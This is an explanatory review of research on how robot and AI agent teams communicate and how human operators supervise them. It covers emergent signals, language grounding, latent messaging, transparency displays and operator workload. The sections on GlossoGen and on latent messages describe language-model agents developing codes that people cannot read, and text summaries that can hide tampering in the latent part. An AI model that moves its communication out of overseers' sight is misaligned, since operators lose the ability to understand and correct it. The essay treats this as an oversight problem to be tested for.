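When robot A sees rubble in the west corridor, it sends X, and robot B correctly goes east. When B sees the same rubble, it sends Y, and A correctly goes east. The team never makes a mistake, even though X means "west blocked" from A and "east blocked" from B.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can learn such habits by themselves. The agents took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two situations and two actions. The sender couldn't see what the receiver did, and both learned only from the shared reward. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward. But the receiver's action matched what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the 1,000 repetitions, the agents nearly always agreed on what the signals meant, and in another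 40% they almost never did.

The problem appeared when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was still only 0.80 on a scale from −1 (constant failure) to 1 (constant success). Groups that had shared meanings from the start adapted to the newcomer, while the others struggled. An operator who has learned A's code is in a similar position to the newcomer, because if she uses it to read B's messages, she will read every one as its opposite.

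When three agents all practised with each other from the start, they agreed on the meanings in 98% of rounds and could later work with a fourth. Three agents were not enough if two of them never practised together. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants only two agents could train them with a third and then remove it. The agents were very simple, and robots that can watch each other act may notice a misunderstanding sooner. Still, a team's success rate is poor evidence that its members share a code, so developers should also test them with unfamiliar partners.

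### Teaching agents to use words

Language grounding avoids some of these problems by training agents to use words with agreed human meanings. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) did this with agents that hunt prey, collect objects or find landmarks in simple simulated worlds. For each task, they wrote a program that describes what an agent can see in phrases such as "Prey North". The agents learn from these descriptions while learning the task.

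The training minimises the sum of four losses, which are measures of error:

L = β₁ L_policy + β₂ L_value + β₃ L_caption + β₄ L_match

The policy loss favours actions that lead to more reward, and the value loss improves the agent's estimate of future reward. The caption loss teaches the agent to describe what it sees:

L_caption = −Σ log p(correct word | observation, earlier words)

If the right description is "Prey North" and the agent gives "Prey" a probability of 0.9 and "North" 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. Raising the probability of "North" to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.21. The matching loss trains the agent to understand descriptions by making the latent vectors of a description and its scene similar, and those of mismatched pairs different. The β weights keep the four losses about equally influential.

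On all five tasks, the agents that used words ended up performing better than three kinds of agents with emergent signals. They also sent less data. Their messages averaged 1.19 words from vocabularies of 6 to 11 words, which an efficient code can fit in three or four bits. The emergent signals consisted of two or four decimal numbers, or 64 to 128 bits at the usual precision.

Readable messages were only part of the reason for the improvement. In one of the hunting tasks, agents that learned the descriptions but never sent a message did better than silent agents that had not learned them. TacitVLA also benefited from learning to write text that it didn't use. Most of the agents with emergent signals trained without the descriptions, so comparing them with agents that sent readable messages partly measures the value of extra teaching. One kind, however, learned to make its signals resemble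 the descriptions. It was usually the best of the three, but on one task it did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate.

Toquebiau and colleagues also formed teams of four from agents that had trained separately. Mixing them reduced success for all the agents that communicated, but those that used words declined only moderately and remained the best in every combination. Their words had the same meanings in each training run, although their coordination habits could still differ.

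The test of communication with people was much more limited and had no human participants. The researchers inserted words such as "north" into the agents' incoming messages, and the agents became more likely to move in the named direction, though "west" had a less clear effect. This shows that the words influence the agents' actions, but not that a person under pressure could direct or understand the agents.

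*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) reports a test closer to the operator's job, in which teams received corrections in ordinary language. A team with language grounding adjusted its strategy after 70–72% of the corrections, usually within one or two decisions, while a team without it did so after about 50%. Even with language grounding, more than a quarter of the corrections had no prompt effect, so an operator would still have to check whether B had changed its route.

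The main difficulty with language grounding is producing the descriptions. In a grid world, a short program can write them because the simulator records where everything is. For a damaged building, people or other software would have to label rubble, survivors and unstable floors in many images, and any labelling mistakes would carry over into the messages. Agents also can't report anything the vocabulary leaves out. With Toquebiau and colleagues' six words for hunting, for example, an agent can't report that a path is blocked.

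### When English stops being readable

Language models can already write English, so developers can skip this training and let robots exchange ordinary sentences, though the messages may stop resembling ordinary English over time. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents an emergency involving an alien patient. One agent could see the patient's symptoms, and the other had the treatment instructions. Each character they sent used up one second of the available time.

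The agents kept writing English when they had 2,000 seconds per round, but when they had only 150 seconds and could discuss their performance between rounds, they often developed abbreviated codes that people couldn't understand. A standard measure of how surprising the messages would be as English rose from about 320 to 1,700. The codes had their own grammar, so the agents could combine parts of them into new messages. The codes were also important for success because plain English took too much time.

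A robot team with a weak radio link would face similar pressure. But the agents needed discussions between rounds to agree on a code, and those messages used up no time. Developers could prevent such discussions, or record them and have records that might serve as a code book. Preventing them may not be enough if some robots on the team already use a code. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new agents could learn a code just by observing how others used it, even if they were too weak to invent one.

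### Do readable messages reduce performance?

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, argues that agents coordinate less efficiently when they have to use a human-designed code. In the experiment, two agents had to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid. Some pairs developed their own use for four symbols, while others had to use the symbols to report the treasure's direction from them. Pairs using the human-designed code averaged 43.2 steps, 50.5% more than the 28.7 steps of pairs using emergent signals.

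However, the agents didn't need to communicate. Each could see its own position and the treasure, and was allowed to stay still. If both had walked to the treasure and waited, they would have met within eight steps. Both groups were therefore far from a good solution after 500 rounds of training. The result suggests that the fixed code interfered with learning more than the emergent signals did, but it doesn't show that readable messages limit what a trained team can achieve. Zhang also reports that the emergent signals carried 2.6 bits per symbol, but with four possible symbols, each can carry at most 2.

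Other comparisons give a more mixed picture:

| Study | Task | More readable message | Less readable message | Result (more readable first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choose one of two corridors | One bit | 64 numbers | 98.8% and 99.7% correct |
| Toquebiau and colleagues | Hunt, collect or find landmarks | 1.19 words on average | 2 or 4 numbers | Words better on all five tasks |
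| Karten and colleagues, easy junction | Avoid other cars | One of a limited set of signals | Any list of numbers | 99.3% success for both |
| Karten and colleagues, harder junction | Avoid other cars | One of a limited set of signals | Any list of numbers | 95.9% and 99.7% success |
| Zhang | Meet at a treasure | Fixed code of 4 symbols | 4 emergent symbols | 43.2 and 28.7 steps |

These differences depend on the task and the vocabulary as well as on readability. One bit is enough if the robots only need to know which of two corridors is blocked. A few direction words work for a hunt, because the agents mainly need to know where the prey is. At a busy junction, a limited set of signals may leave out details about the other cars that an unrestricted list of numbers can include. Readable messages seem most likely to reduce performance when the vocabulary lacks something the task requires,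 or when putting the message into words takes too long.

### The information-density argument

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a review of latent communication between language models, makes a more general case for unreadable messages. A token from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits, or about 15 to 17 for a typical model. The latent vector from which the model chooses that token can hold more than 40,000 bits. The vector can represent the alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was, but most of this information is lost when the model picks one token.

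The comparison is only about capacity, though, and Liu acknowledges that a larger message doesn't necessarily contain more useful information. A sentence also has many tokens. If B only has to learn which corridor is blocked, the other 39,999 bits don't help it. They might help if A had to convey the exact shape of a gap B must fit through, which would be hard to describe in words.

Some evidence suggests that language models benefit from latent messages. *Latent-Lens* (2026) cites a method in which identical models exchanged latent vectors and gained up to 14.6% in accuracy over debating in text, with less delay. It also cites a finding that 28% to 73% of the text that agents send each other is redundant. But these models work on language tasks and have a large vocabulary, whereas Toquebiau and colleagues' agents were small networks learning a few words along with a physical task. Neither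 result shows which kind of message would be better for a team of search robots.

The radio link matters too. Liu points out that sending a latent message saves time only if

time saved > set-up time + S / B + time to convert and insert the message

where S is the size of the message and B is the bandwidth. The time saved comes mainly from not having to write and read text. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each is about 131,000 bits, which would take 1.3 seconds over a weak link of 100,000 bits per second. A warning of 100 characters would take less than a hundredth of a second. The much smaller vector from *Latent Telepathy* would take about two hundredths, so latent messages needn't be slow if the encoder is designed for the task.

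Liu recommends latent messages for closely connected agents whose exchanges nobody needs to read, and text where people have to supervise or where different organisations' systems work together. A team can also send both. A could send "west corridor blocked" for the operator to read, along with a latent vector that gives B the details. (Encryption can keep the text from opponents, so secrecy alone is no reason to do without it.)

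The text is then only as useful as its connection to the vector. If A's vector represents a clear corridor, the operator will read a warning that B never received in that form. Liu cites evidence that checking only the text can miss tampering with the latent part. Engineers could test the connection as they test reasoning traces, by keeping the text, swapping in a vector from a scene with a clear corridor, and seeing which one B follows.

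## How people react when robots communicate silently

When robot A warns robot B by radio, people nearby hear nothing, so a firefighter in the corridor only sees B turn round. A could also speak the warning aloud, which would be slower and noisier but would tell the firefighter why B had turned. Researchers have mostly tested whether people are more comfortable when robots speak aloud to each other, and have rarely tested whether it helps people notice that something has gone wrong.

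### Passing on search instructions

Williams, Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Covert Robot-Robot Communication*, simulated a search after a nuclear accident. Participants expected to brief two robots, one to look for survivors and the other for radiation, but only one arrived. It said the other was still charging and offered to pass on that robot's instructions, including the order in which to search the four quarters of a room full of cardboard boxes.

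In the spoken version, the messenger drove up to the other robot and repeated the instructions aloud, and the other robot replied "Okay". In the silent version, participants walked into the room and found the other robot already following their instructions, so they had to assume the robots had communicated silently.

*Is Robot Telepathy Acceptable?* (Williams, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) had already reported on the first 28 participants. It found no significant difference between the two versions and concluded that silent communication seemed acceptable. But the messenger had always been the same robot, a sleek telepresence machine, while the other robot was short and squat. The researchers therefore swapped the robots' roles, tested another 28 people and analysed all 56 together.

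In the combined sample, people found silent robots more unsettling than speaking ones, with average ratings of 3.29 and 2.12 on a scale from 1 (not creepy or unsettling) to 9. Silence had no significant effect on how trustworthy, cooperative or efficient people thought the robots were, although Williams and colleagues had expected people to give silent robots credit for efficiency.

Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so silence made the robots slightly creepier but not frightening. The statistical evidence is also modest. The survey had 64 questions, and the analysis tested for effects of the participant's gender, the messenger and the robot in question as well as silence. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. The unsettling effect is more credible than most because it was one of four predictions. However, its p-value of 0.02 would not be significant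 after a standard correction for testing four predictions, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

The two versions differed in more than sound. People in the spoken version heard the robot repeat their instructions correctly, while people in the silent version found a robot at work before they expected it. Either difference could have affected how they felt. Nearly all the participants were students meeting these robots for the first time, and people in a nearby room secretly operated both robots. The experiment did not measure whether anyone supervised the robots better.

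### Beeps can be worse than silence

Earlier experiments had found no harm in silent communication, but Williams and colleagues point out that the people in them were only watching and had no stake in what the robots exchanged. In one, by Fraune and Šabanović, people filled in surveys while three beeping robots wandered around them. Some were told that the robots did not communicate with each other, and others were told that they communicated over the internet or by beeping. What people were told made no significant difference to their attitudes, and they tended to think the robots were communicating aloud regardless.

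Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock (2023), in *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?*, compared how people react when two robots exchange information silently, in beeps, or in natural language. People trusted the robots less and felt more excluded when the robots beeped than when the robots communicated silently or in natural language. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock suggest that people are over-sensitive to signs of ostracism, such as beeps they can't understand.

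The two experiments are compatible because feeling unsettled differs from feeling excluded. Neither found that silence reduced trust compared with speech. Together they suggest that an audible signal can worsen people's reactions if it draws attention to a conversation they can't follow. People may even suspect the robots of working against them, a possibility *scammed by robots* raises about games between one person and two robots.

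### What people think the robots told each other

A robot may not have to repeat a whole message aloud to make a good impression. In an experiment by Tan, Reig and colleagues, in *From One to Another*, a humanoid receptionist robot asked 36 people where they wanted to go and how fast they liked to walk. It then called a wheeled robot to guide them. Each person encountered one of three versions:

| Version | What the receptionist said about the information | Guide's competence (1–7) |
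|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | 5.32 |
| Acknowledgement | That it had sent the guide the details | 6.25 |
| Full recital | The destination and walking speed | 6.28 |

The short acknowledgement worked about as well as the full recital. The differences from the silent version were significant in the final questionnaire, but not in the competence ratings that people gave after each encounter. Trust in the guide did not differ significantly, but it averaged 6.0 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

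The robots' spoken exchange was partly for show. Tan and colleagues describe a wireless link that sent the guide its destination and returned a signal when it arrived. Participants' preferred walking speed had no effect on the guide, and the researchers had told them so in advance. Yet 34 of the 36 participants believed the guide knew their preferred speed, including at least ten of the 12 in the silent group, where the receptionist had never mentioned passing it on.

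An operator could make the same mistake. If A says "west corridor blocked" but the radio message is lost, anyone who hears A will assume that B knows. The announcement shows only what A's software put into words. A reply from B such as "Warning received, west corridor blocked, turning back" would be more informative, because it covers both what B received and what B is doing about it. The "Okay" in the search experiment confirmed that a message had arrived but not its contents.

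Engineers would still have to check that B's sentence was faithful. Mistakes are also harder to trace when robots say nothing. Williams and colleagues note that after a silent exchange, people can't tell whether the messenger passed on the wrong instructions or the other robot failed to follow them.

### Robots that explain their joint work

Robots that say everything aloud soon become tedious, so Singh, Baranwal and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden tried to make them more concise. In *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (2020), three Pepper humanoids move objects around a numbered grid on a table while explaining their plan. The method follows the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as necessary and no more.

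Software divides the plan into groups of up to four consecutive actions that involve the same robot or the same object. Suppose the plan is:

1. Robot A moves the yellow object from cell 2 to cell 3.
2. Robot B moves it from cell 3 to cell 6.
3. Robot C moves the green object from cell 4 to cell 1.
4. Robot A moves it from cell 1 to cell 2.
5. Robot A moves it from cell 2 to cell 5.

The software makes two groups, one for each object, so the robots need two announcements instead of five. Within a group, a robot can name the object once and then call it "it".

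Singh and colleagues tested the grouping with 25 people who watched videos of the robots. After the first video, they had to write down what the robots had done. They later ranked all three videos:

| How the robots grouped their actions | Average memory score (0–1) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| By robot or object | 0.61 | 2.08 |
| One action at a time | 0.58 | 2.40 |
| At random | 0.29 | 1.52 |

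People significantly preferred the random version, even though those who saw it first remembered the least. Two people said the robots seemed to be really interacting only in this version. The differences in memory were not statistically significant, as only eight or nine people took the test for each version. Grouping by robot or object did only slightly better than announcing every action separately.

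The experiment didn't test whether robots should leave out what listeners already know, because every version named all the robots, objects and cells. The ratings don't support Umeå University's statement that the study suggests people find robots with these conversational skills more natural. On a scale from 1 (fake) to 5 (natural), the grouped version averaged 3.04 and the random one 3.24, and the differences between the versions were not significant.

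### Feeling included and noticing a fault

In interviews for *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), several participants said that hearing robots speak to each other made it easier to understand what the robots were doing and to help or intervene. These are opinions, though, and the Umeå experiment suggests that what people like may differ from what helps them follow the robots.

*Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Thomas, 2019) measured people's performance directly. Its robots collect goods from loading points. A robot that has to wait for goods chirps, which signals to other robots within earshot that one is already waiting. People nearby can hear the same chirp, so the message doesn't need a translation that could misstate it.

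In the experiment, 26 people played Tetris on one laptop while 20 simulated robots worked on another. About once a minute, a loading point moved out of place, and the participant had to drag it back. Everyone did one five-minute trial with the chirps and one without. Of about 130 faults in each case, they missed 3 with the chirps and 15 without. They also reacted faster with the chirps, and the robots delivered about 3% more goods.

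Yet only 13 of the 26 participants preferred the trial with sound. The chirps helped both groups, and those who preferred silence did almost exactly as well as the others, so an operator's preference is a poor guide to which kind of message she needs.

In Thomas's experiment, beeps improved supervision, but in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock's, they reduced trust. One possible reason is that Thomas told his participants what the beeps meant. Nobody has tested this explanation by telling only some participants in the same task what the beeps mean.

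Thomas compared the chirps only with silence, so a purpose-built alarm might have worked better. The robots also chirped during ordinary waits, but people did not make significantly more unnecessary checks with the sound on. Thomas did not report how the chirps affected people's scores in Tetris, their main task.

### Full speech, summaries, requests and alerts

Deciding, sending the command and halting B take up eleven of the operator's twenty seconds, which leaves nine for her to find out what is happening. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the options compare as follows:

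| Form | Example | Time to get the information | Total before B halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speech | A 25-word warning with the location and new route | 10 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Summary | "West blocked, B turning back" | 2 seconds | 13 seconds |
| On request | A five-word question and a five-word answer | 4 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Alert | A half-second tone, then six seconds to read the screen | 6.5 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

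Full speech takes too long here. Robots exchanging six such messages a minute would also be talking continuously and could drown out a survivor calling for help, whereas summaries would take up 12 seconds of each minute. Short spoken messages can help busy people. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) reports that in realistic medical training, a robotic crash cart that told staff where to find equipment reduced their mental demand and effort compared with an ordinary cart. However, that robot was speaking to people who needed its information, not to another robot.

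Messages on request make no noise until someone asks. But the operator has to realise there is something to ask about, and the four seconds don't include the time this takes. Messages on request seem best suited to details, such as which camera image led A to report rubble, but none of these experiments tested them.

The operator would soon ignore a tone that sounded for every message, but B's failure to confirm a warning within two seconds would justify an alert. Such an alert works only if the robots detect the problem. If A mistakes a plastic sheet for rubble and B confirms the warning, no alert sounds.

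Williams and colleagues suggest that robots send information wirelessly and also say it aloud for the people around them, so speaking need not slow the robots down. They think silence may be acceptable when nobody is present or watching remotely, when people have no use for the information, or when the robots exchange it too often to put into words. Speech may also be unwise if an opponent could hear it.

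If B acts on the wireless message immediately, though, it may have turned before the announcement ends. The firefighter in the corridor would learn why B turned but have no chance to object. Before an action that nobody can undo, such as pushing a beam aside, B would have to announce its plan and wait. The operator in the vehicle outside can't hear B's loudspeaker, so she would need the same message by radio or on her screen before the wait begins.

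## Whether explanations help operators supervise robots

A message that reaches the operator in time is useful only if it improves her decision. Researchers have tested whether messages do this mostly with software that recommends plans for simulated uncrewed vehicles, because they can count how often people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

### Three levels on one screen

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes the model behind many of these experiments, the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent in this model is any software or robot that acts with some independence. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model applies these steps to the agent itself. For robot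 B, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | Question | Line on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is B doing? | "Going to storeroom, 6 m before blockage" |
| 2 | Why? | "Storeroom not searched. Robot A reports rubble beyond it" |
| 3 | What does B expect, and how sure is it? | "At the door in 30 seconds. 30% chance that the door is jammed" |

Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only levels 1 and 3. Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this. Here the operator would know from the first line alone that B isn't about to drive into the rubble. If she had time, she could use the second line to check B's reason against A's camera image.

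### An experiment with several vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people defended a simulated base with uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

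The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one, from which its figures follow by subtraction:

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
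|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column combines the other two across five right recommendations and three wrong ones. People with the simplest display did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting Plan A. Reasons helped people both accept right plans and reject wrong ones, while uncertainties mainly helped them reject wrong ones. Neither response time nor workload differed significantly between the displays.

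These results are encouraging, but the agent's explanations were always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. People could compare a true description of the agent's reasoning with a message the agent had not considered. An explanation from B would help less if B's perception were wrong, because the explanation would repeat the error.

More information can also make decisions worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. This benefit disappeared when the agent also said how old the report was, for example one hour. People may have wondered whether the fog had cleared since then, which they couldn't determine.

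### Why higher trust is not the goal

Appropriate reliance means accepting a robot's decision when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An acceptance rate doesn't measure this. Suppose an operator judges 100 recommendations with each of two displays, and 80 of each hundred are right:

| | Display 1 | Display 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
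| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 4 |

The operator accepts 80% of the recommendations with either display, but catches four times as many errors with Display 1. With Display 2, she accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same 80% rate, so she would do as well by accepting 80% of them at random.

Researchers often measure the difference with a quantity called sensitivity:

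d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right recommendations she accepts, F is the share of wrong ones she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. d′ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5, for Display 1 and zero for Display 2.

If a new display merely made her trust the robot more, she might accept all 100 recommendations. She would then stop rejecting correct ones, but she would also accept all 20 wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Rejecting a good route might delay B by thirty seconds, while accepting a bad one might bring down the ceiling.

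### Later experiments with less encouraging results

Even a higher d′ doesn't necessarily mean people catch more errors, because d′ also rises when they accept more of the right recommendations. This happened in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The software recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

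The simpler display showed how heavily the software weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed the software's calculations and the hazards it had included. If the software had left out a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive person could see the mistake.

With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the software. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more transparent software caught fewer errors.

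About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These labels were well calibrated, since the software was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident. Showing them made no overall difference. When the software was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used a similar task with 193 people. The software was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Both displays showed some of the software's reasoning, and the fuller one also showed how it had calculated its scores. With the fuller display, people were better at accepting correct recommendations while also judging whether the information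 behind each one was accurate (94% against 88%), and they made correct decisions in an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0.

The fuller display again made no significant difference to how many errors people caught. People who had it caught 76% of the errors when the software was less reliable and 65% when it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the more reliable software less closely. The researchers didn't record where people looked, so people may instead have read the calculations without understanding them.

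Mercado and colleagues' participants may have caught more errors because the list of uncertainties showed them what to check. In the later experiments, people had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number among several calculations. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this possible reason needs to be tested separately.

Reviews of the wider research don't settle the question. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experimental studies and found a promising overall trend for transparency when people judged an agent's proposals or supervised it. Only four of the studies reported using experts. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency could still have an effect, helping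 in some tasks and harming in others.

Information about what automation is doing can help or hinder operators, depending on the design. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that in experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and detected more problems when information about automatic activity appeared beside individual components. In another experiment, separate displays showed what an agent was doing across the whole plant, and operators detected fewer problems and checked less often. The two designs also involved different kinds of automation, so the position of the information may not be the only cause.

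### Following a faulty robot

People can rely too much on a robot even when it explains nothing. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm sounded. All 26 people, including those who had just seen the robot make mistakes, followed its directions to an exit instead of leaving by the door they had come in through.

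In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come. A survivor in the damaged building might likewise follow robot B towards the rubble, assuming a rescue robot knows the way out. A light or sign that makes B look more authoritative could increase this risk.

The same research group found more caution in a virtual evacuation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people choose whether to use a robot's guidance in each of two rounds of a maze. Bad guidance in the first round reduced their reported trust by about half, and people with less trust were less likely to use the robot again. The study was not a direct replication, and real smoke and a physical robot may affect people differently from a maze on a screen. Designers therefore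 can't assume that one visible mistake will make people appropriately careful in an emergency.

### Explaining an underwater vehicle

Operators of autonomous underwater vehicles often can't see the vehicle and receive only occasional data from it. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested explanations with 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles. Each person watched three mission videos in which an operator asked questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?"

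One group of seven saw several detailed reasons, another saw the single most likely reason in detail, and the third saw several short reasons. A short answer might be that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. The detailed version added why it needed the fix and how deep it was going. The average ratings were:

| Explanation | "Helps me understand how the vehicles work" (1–7) | "Helps me understand what they were doing" (1–7) | Trust |
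|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
| Several short reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

Explanations that gave several short reasons scored significantly higher on both questions about understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. People shown only one reason therefore saw the system replace its explanation, while those shown all the possible reasons had less cause for surprise.

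For experts, a brief list of possible causes may be better than a long explanation of one. But the participants rated their own mental models, and nobody tested whether those models were accurate. Stopping the video and asking participants what the vehicle would do next could have tested this.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues based their explanations on an expert who watched missions and described what the vehicle was probably doing. They turned these descriptions into a decision tree that software could consult. They value this approach because it works with any control system, including a neural network. But because the explanations rely on an observer's interpretation, they may not reflect how the control system actually makes decisions.

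### Decisions and ratings

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's perception of the collaboration but not the team's performance. This is another reason to measure decisions separately from opinions, since a designer who relied only on a questionnaire would have concluded that the communication worked.

Ratings also may not reflect a real improvement. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the fuller display made people faster and better at accepting correct recommendations, but it didn't increase their trust. Trust depended on the software's reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable version and 2.30 for the less reliable one.

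Explanations can also affect how much moral responsibility people take on. In his doctoral research, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) studied agents that divide morally sensitive decisions between themselves and people. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when it explained the possible consequences. That matters if a firefighter has to choose between searching for a victim and protecting colleagues, though the findings don't show that people made better choices.

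Verhagen's simulations suggest that the effects of explanations depend on how closely people and agents have to work together, and that acting jointly may help people judge when to trust an agent. For example, a person carrying debris with a robot can feel when it loses its grip, while an operator in a vehicle outside can only watch a screen. Verhagen also designed a firefighting robot system that proposes and explains its next destination while driving there by itself, so the operator doesn't have to steer it through smoke using a camera.

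### When requests exceed one person's capacity

Even a good explanation takes time to read, and an operator supervising several robots has to divide their attention between them. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulated reconnaissance mission in which one person controlled four vehicles. The workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, particularly when the operator had to communicate.

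A simple calculation shows why. The time an operator needs for requests in each minute is

busy time = N × r × (d + s)

where N is the number of robots, r is how many requests each sends per minute, d is the time per decision and s is the time to switch attention from one robot to another. Suppose each robot sends one request every two minutes and switching takes 5 seconds. With Gegoff and colleagues' average decision times, each request takes 18.5 seconds with the fuller display or 23 seconds with the other.

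The operator runs out of time when the busy time passes 60 seconds per minute, but delays become a problem much earlier because some requests arrive while she is dealing with others. If requests arrive at random and all take the same time T, the average wait before she starts on one is

wait = T × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of her time that is busy. This gives:

| Robots | Busy time per minute, fuller display | Average wait | Busy time per minute, other display | Average wait |
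|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5 s | 4 s | 23 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 28 s | 8 s | 35 s | 16 s |
| 5 | 46 s | 31 s | 58 s | More than 4 minutes |
| 6 | 56 s | Almost 2 minutes | 69 s | Grows without limit |

The longest waits are overestimates if robots send no new requests while waiting for an answer. Even so, a display that saves 4.5 seconds per decision makes a large difference with five robots and very little difference with two.

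Urgent decisions set a much lower limit. In the corridor example, the operator had 3 seconds to spare, and the average wait is longer than that with only two robots. The operator would be too late for some requests despite being idle for more than two thirds of each minute.

Summaries can reduce the operator's load. Suppose software combines the requests from five robots in pairs, such as "A and C both report the west stairs blocked. Send both east?" If each combined request takes the operator 22 seconds instead of 18.5, the average wait still falls from 31 seconds to about 9. However, one wrong answer now misdirects two robots, and the summary may leave out the detail that would have shown only one staircase was blocked.

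Alerts can move urgent requests to the front of the queue. With five robots and the fuller display, an urgent request would still wait about 7 seconds on average if the operator finished her current decision first. To avoid that wait, the alert would have to interrupt her, and she might then need to reread the request she had left. If a robot can't wait even that long, its developers have to choose a safe response in advance, because one operator can't guarantee an answer in time.

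An operator supervising a swarm can't review each robot's decisions and has to judge the group's recommendations or behaviour as a whole. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, whereas trust based on transparency led them to correctly reject more of its mistakes. Two operators could therefore report the same trust in a swarm but differ in how many of its mistakes they stop.

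## Oversight in mixed civilian and military settings

An operator who supervises a swarm knows she has the authority to stop it, but that authority may be unclear when soldiers and civilians use the same robots or work in the same place. Suppose the fire service owns robot A and an army engineer unit owns robot B. The fire service's operator sees B heading for the blocked corridor, but only the army's operator can halt it. Noticing, deciding, sending the command and halting B already take seventeen of the twenty seconds available. If she has to call the army's operator and he needs five seconds to understand and act, the total is at least twenty-two seconds, and B reaches the rubble before it can be stopped.

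### Three kinds of mixing

| Setting | Who has to understand the robot | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One design sold for both uses | Each buyer's operators, and whoever certifies each version | Civilian version: its operator, and authorities with power over the site or product. Military version: its operator and commanders |
| Military robots among civilians | The operator, the commander and the people in its path | The operator and commanders, who sometimes have a duty to stop it |
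| Civilian and military teams in one disaster area or airspace | Both teams' operators, and whoever coordinates them | Usually the team that owns it. The coordinator's powers depend on national law and prior agreements |

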